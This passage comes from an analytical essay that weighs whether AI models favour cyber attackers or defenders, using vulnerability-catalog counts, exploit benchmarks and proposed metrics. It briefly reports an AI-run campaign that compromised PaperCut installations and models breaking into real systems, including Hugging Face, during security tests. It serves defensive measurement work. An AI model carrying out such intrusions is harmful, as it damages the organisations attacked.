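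A later count is slightly less reassuring. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to *CVE trends* (2026), a tool from the security company SOCRadar, CISA added 30 in August 2026, well above the three-year average of 18.9 a month. But it had added 32 in March 2025, when organizations published only about a third as many vulnerabilities as in August 2026. One high month can't establish a trend, and the date of an addition reflects when CISA learned of an attack, which may be long after the attack began.

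Such catalogs also count vulnerabilities, not victims. If a gang uses one old vulnerability against ten clinics this year and 10,000 next year, the count stays at one. The AI-run campaign against PaperCut, which compromised at least 440 installations, would hardly change the count.

Some intrusions don't require a vulnerability listed in these catalogs. Martin notes that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities to do it. These incidents are strong evidence that models can attack real targets, but they don't show how many criminals have tried to use models this way.

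In the autumn of 2026, attackers had better tools than a year earlier, but many of them probably still lacked anything equal to what the Glasswing firms had, so the period is a poor test of what happens once everyone has a model that capable. Epoch AI mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its release in April brought no catastrophe. But GPT-5.5 trailed in a test of building working exploits that Mosk cites, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, and the downloadable GLM-5.2 21.4. GPT-5.5's public version also restricted dangerous cyber requests.

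The quiet months are therefore evidence against an immediate surge in attacks, but weaker evidence about the balance once access is more equal. Criminals may need time to adopt new methods, and victims may not notice an intrusion for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts published in February, before Glasswing launched, concluded that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI in cybersecurity. The measurements since then don't justify a confident judgment either way.

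### Measures that would reveal a shift

A commenter on Tabarrok's essay, finm, proposed measuring how much an attacker must spend to do a million dollars of damage. This comes close to the ratio-for-success if analysts also record the defender's spending. Suppose a gang's cost stays at $100,000 while hospitals double their security budgets. The hospitals would be paying twice as much for the same protection, but the gang's cost alone wouldn't show it. AI makes part of the attacker's cost easier to measure, because researchers can record the cost of running a model to break into a test network. They can't as easily record the cost of finding a buyer for stolen data or avoiding arrest.

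Losses are the measure that matters most to victims, but they depend on the offense-defense balance and on everything else that affects crime. If twice as many companies put valuable records online, losses could double even if each attack remained as hard as before. Analysts would do better to divide losses by the value at risk and to report defense spending alongside them. They should also separate typical losses from the largest ones, since an average over a few years can easily miss a rare catastrophe.

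The time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation shows how quickly attackers work, but it is more informative when compared with the time users take to install the patch. If the time to exploitation falls from 20 days to 10, but the time most users take to patch falls from 30 days to 5, defenders have gained. A reliable estimate of the time to exploitation requires many exploited flaws. Mosk couldn't estimate it for the period after the launch because attackers had exploited only five of the Glasswing firms' new vulnerabilities within 90 days of disclosure.

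The share of flaws that defenders find first most closely measures the contest in the discovery model, but it depends on which flaws analysts count. Mosk's falling share of zero-days is a share of all disclosed flaws, so many harmless discoveries could lower it. Counting only the flaws that attackers eventually use avoids this problem. Of the exploited Glasswing vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers were already using 57 percent when the firms disclosed them. If better models help defenders find dangerous flaws first, that figure should fall, however many other flaws defenders publish.

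Defenders could also estimate how much they have missed. Suppose a company has found 200 flaws in its program, and an independent team then finds 50, of which the company already knew 40. The company has probably found about 80 percent of the flaws, which implies that the program contains about 250. If both teams used the same AI model, they would tend to find the same flaws, and the company would overestimate the share it had found. The second team should therefore use a different method, and preferably include skilled people.

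All of these measures need separate figures for large and small organizations. The 13 Glasswing firms could become much safer while attacks on clinics rose, and a national average weighted by revenue would almost completely hide that rise. Surveys of break-ins, losses and the age of unpatched software at small organizations would help fill the gap in Mosk's data about what happens after a patch ships.
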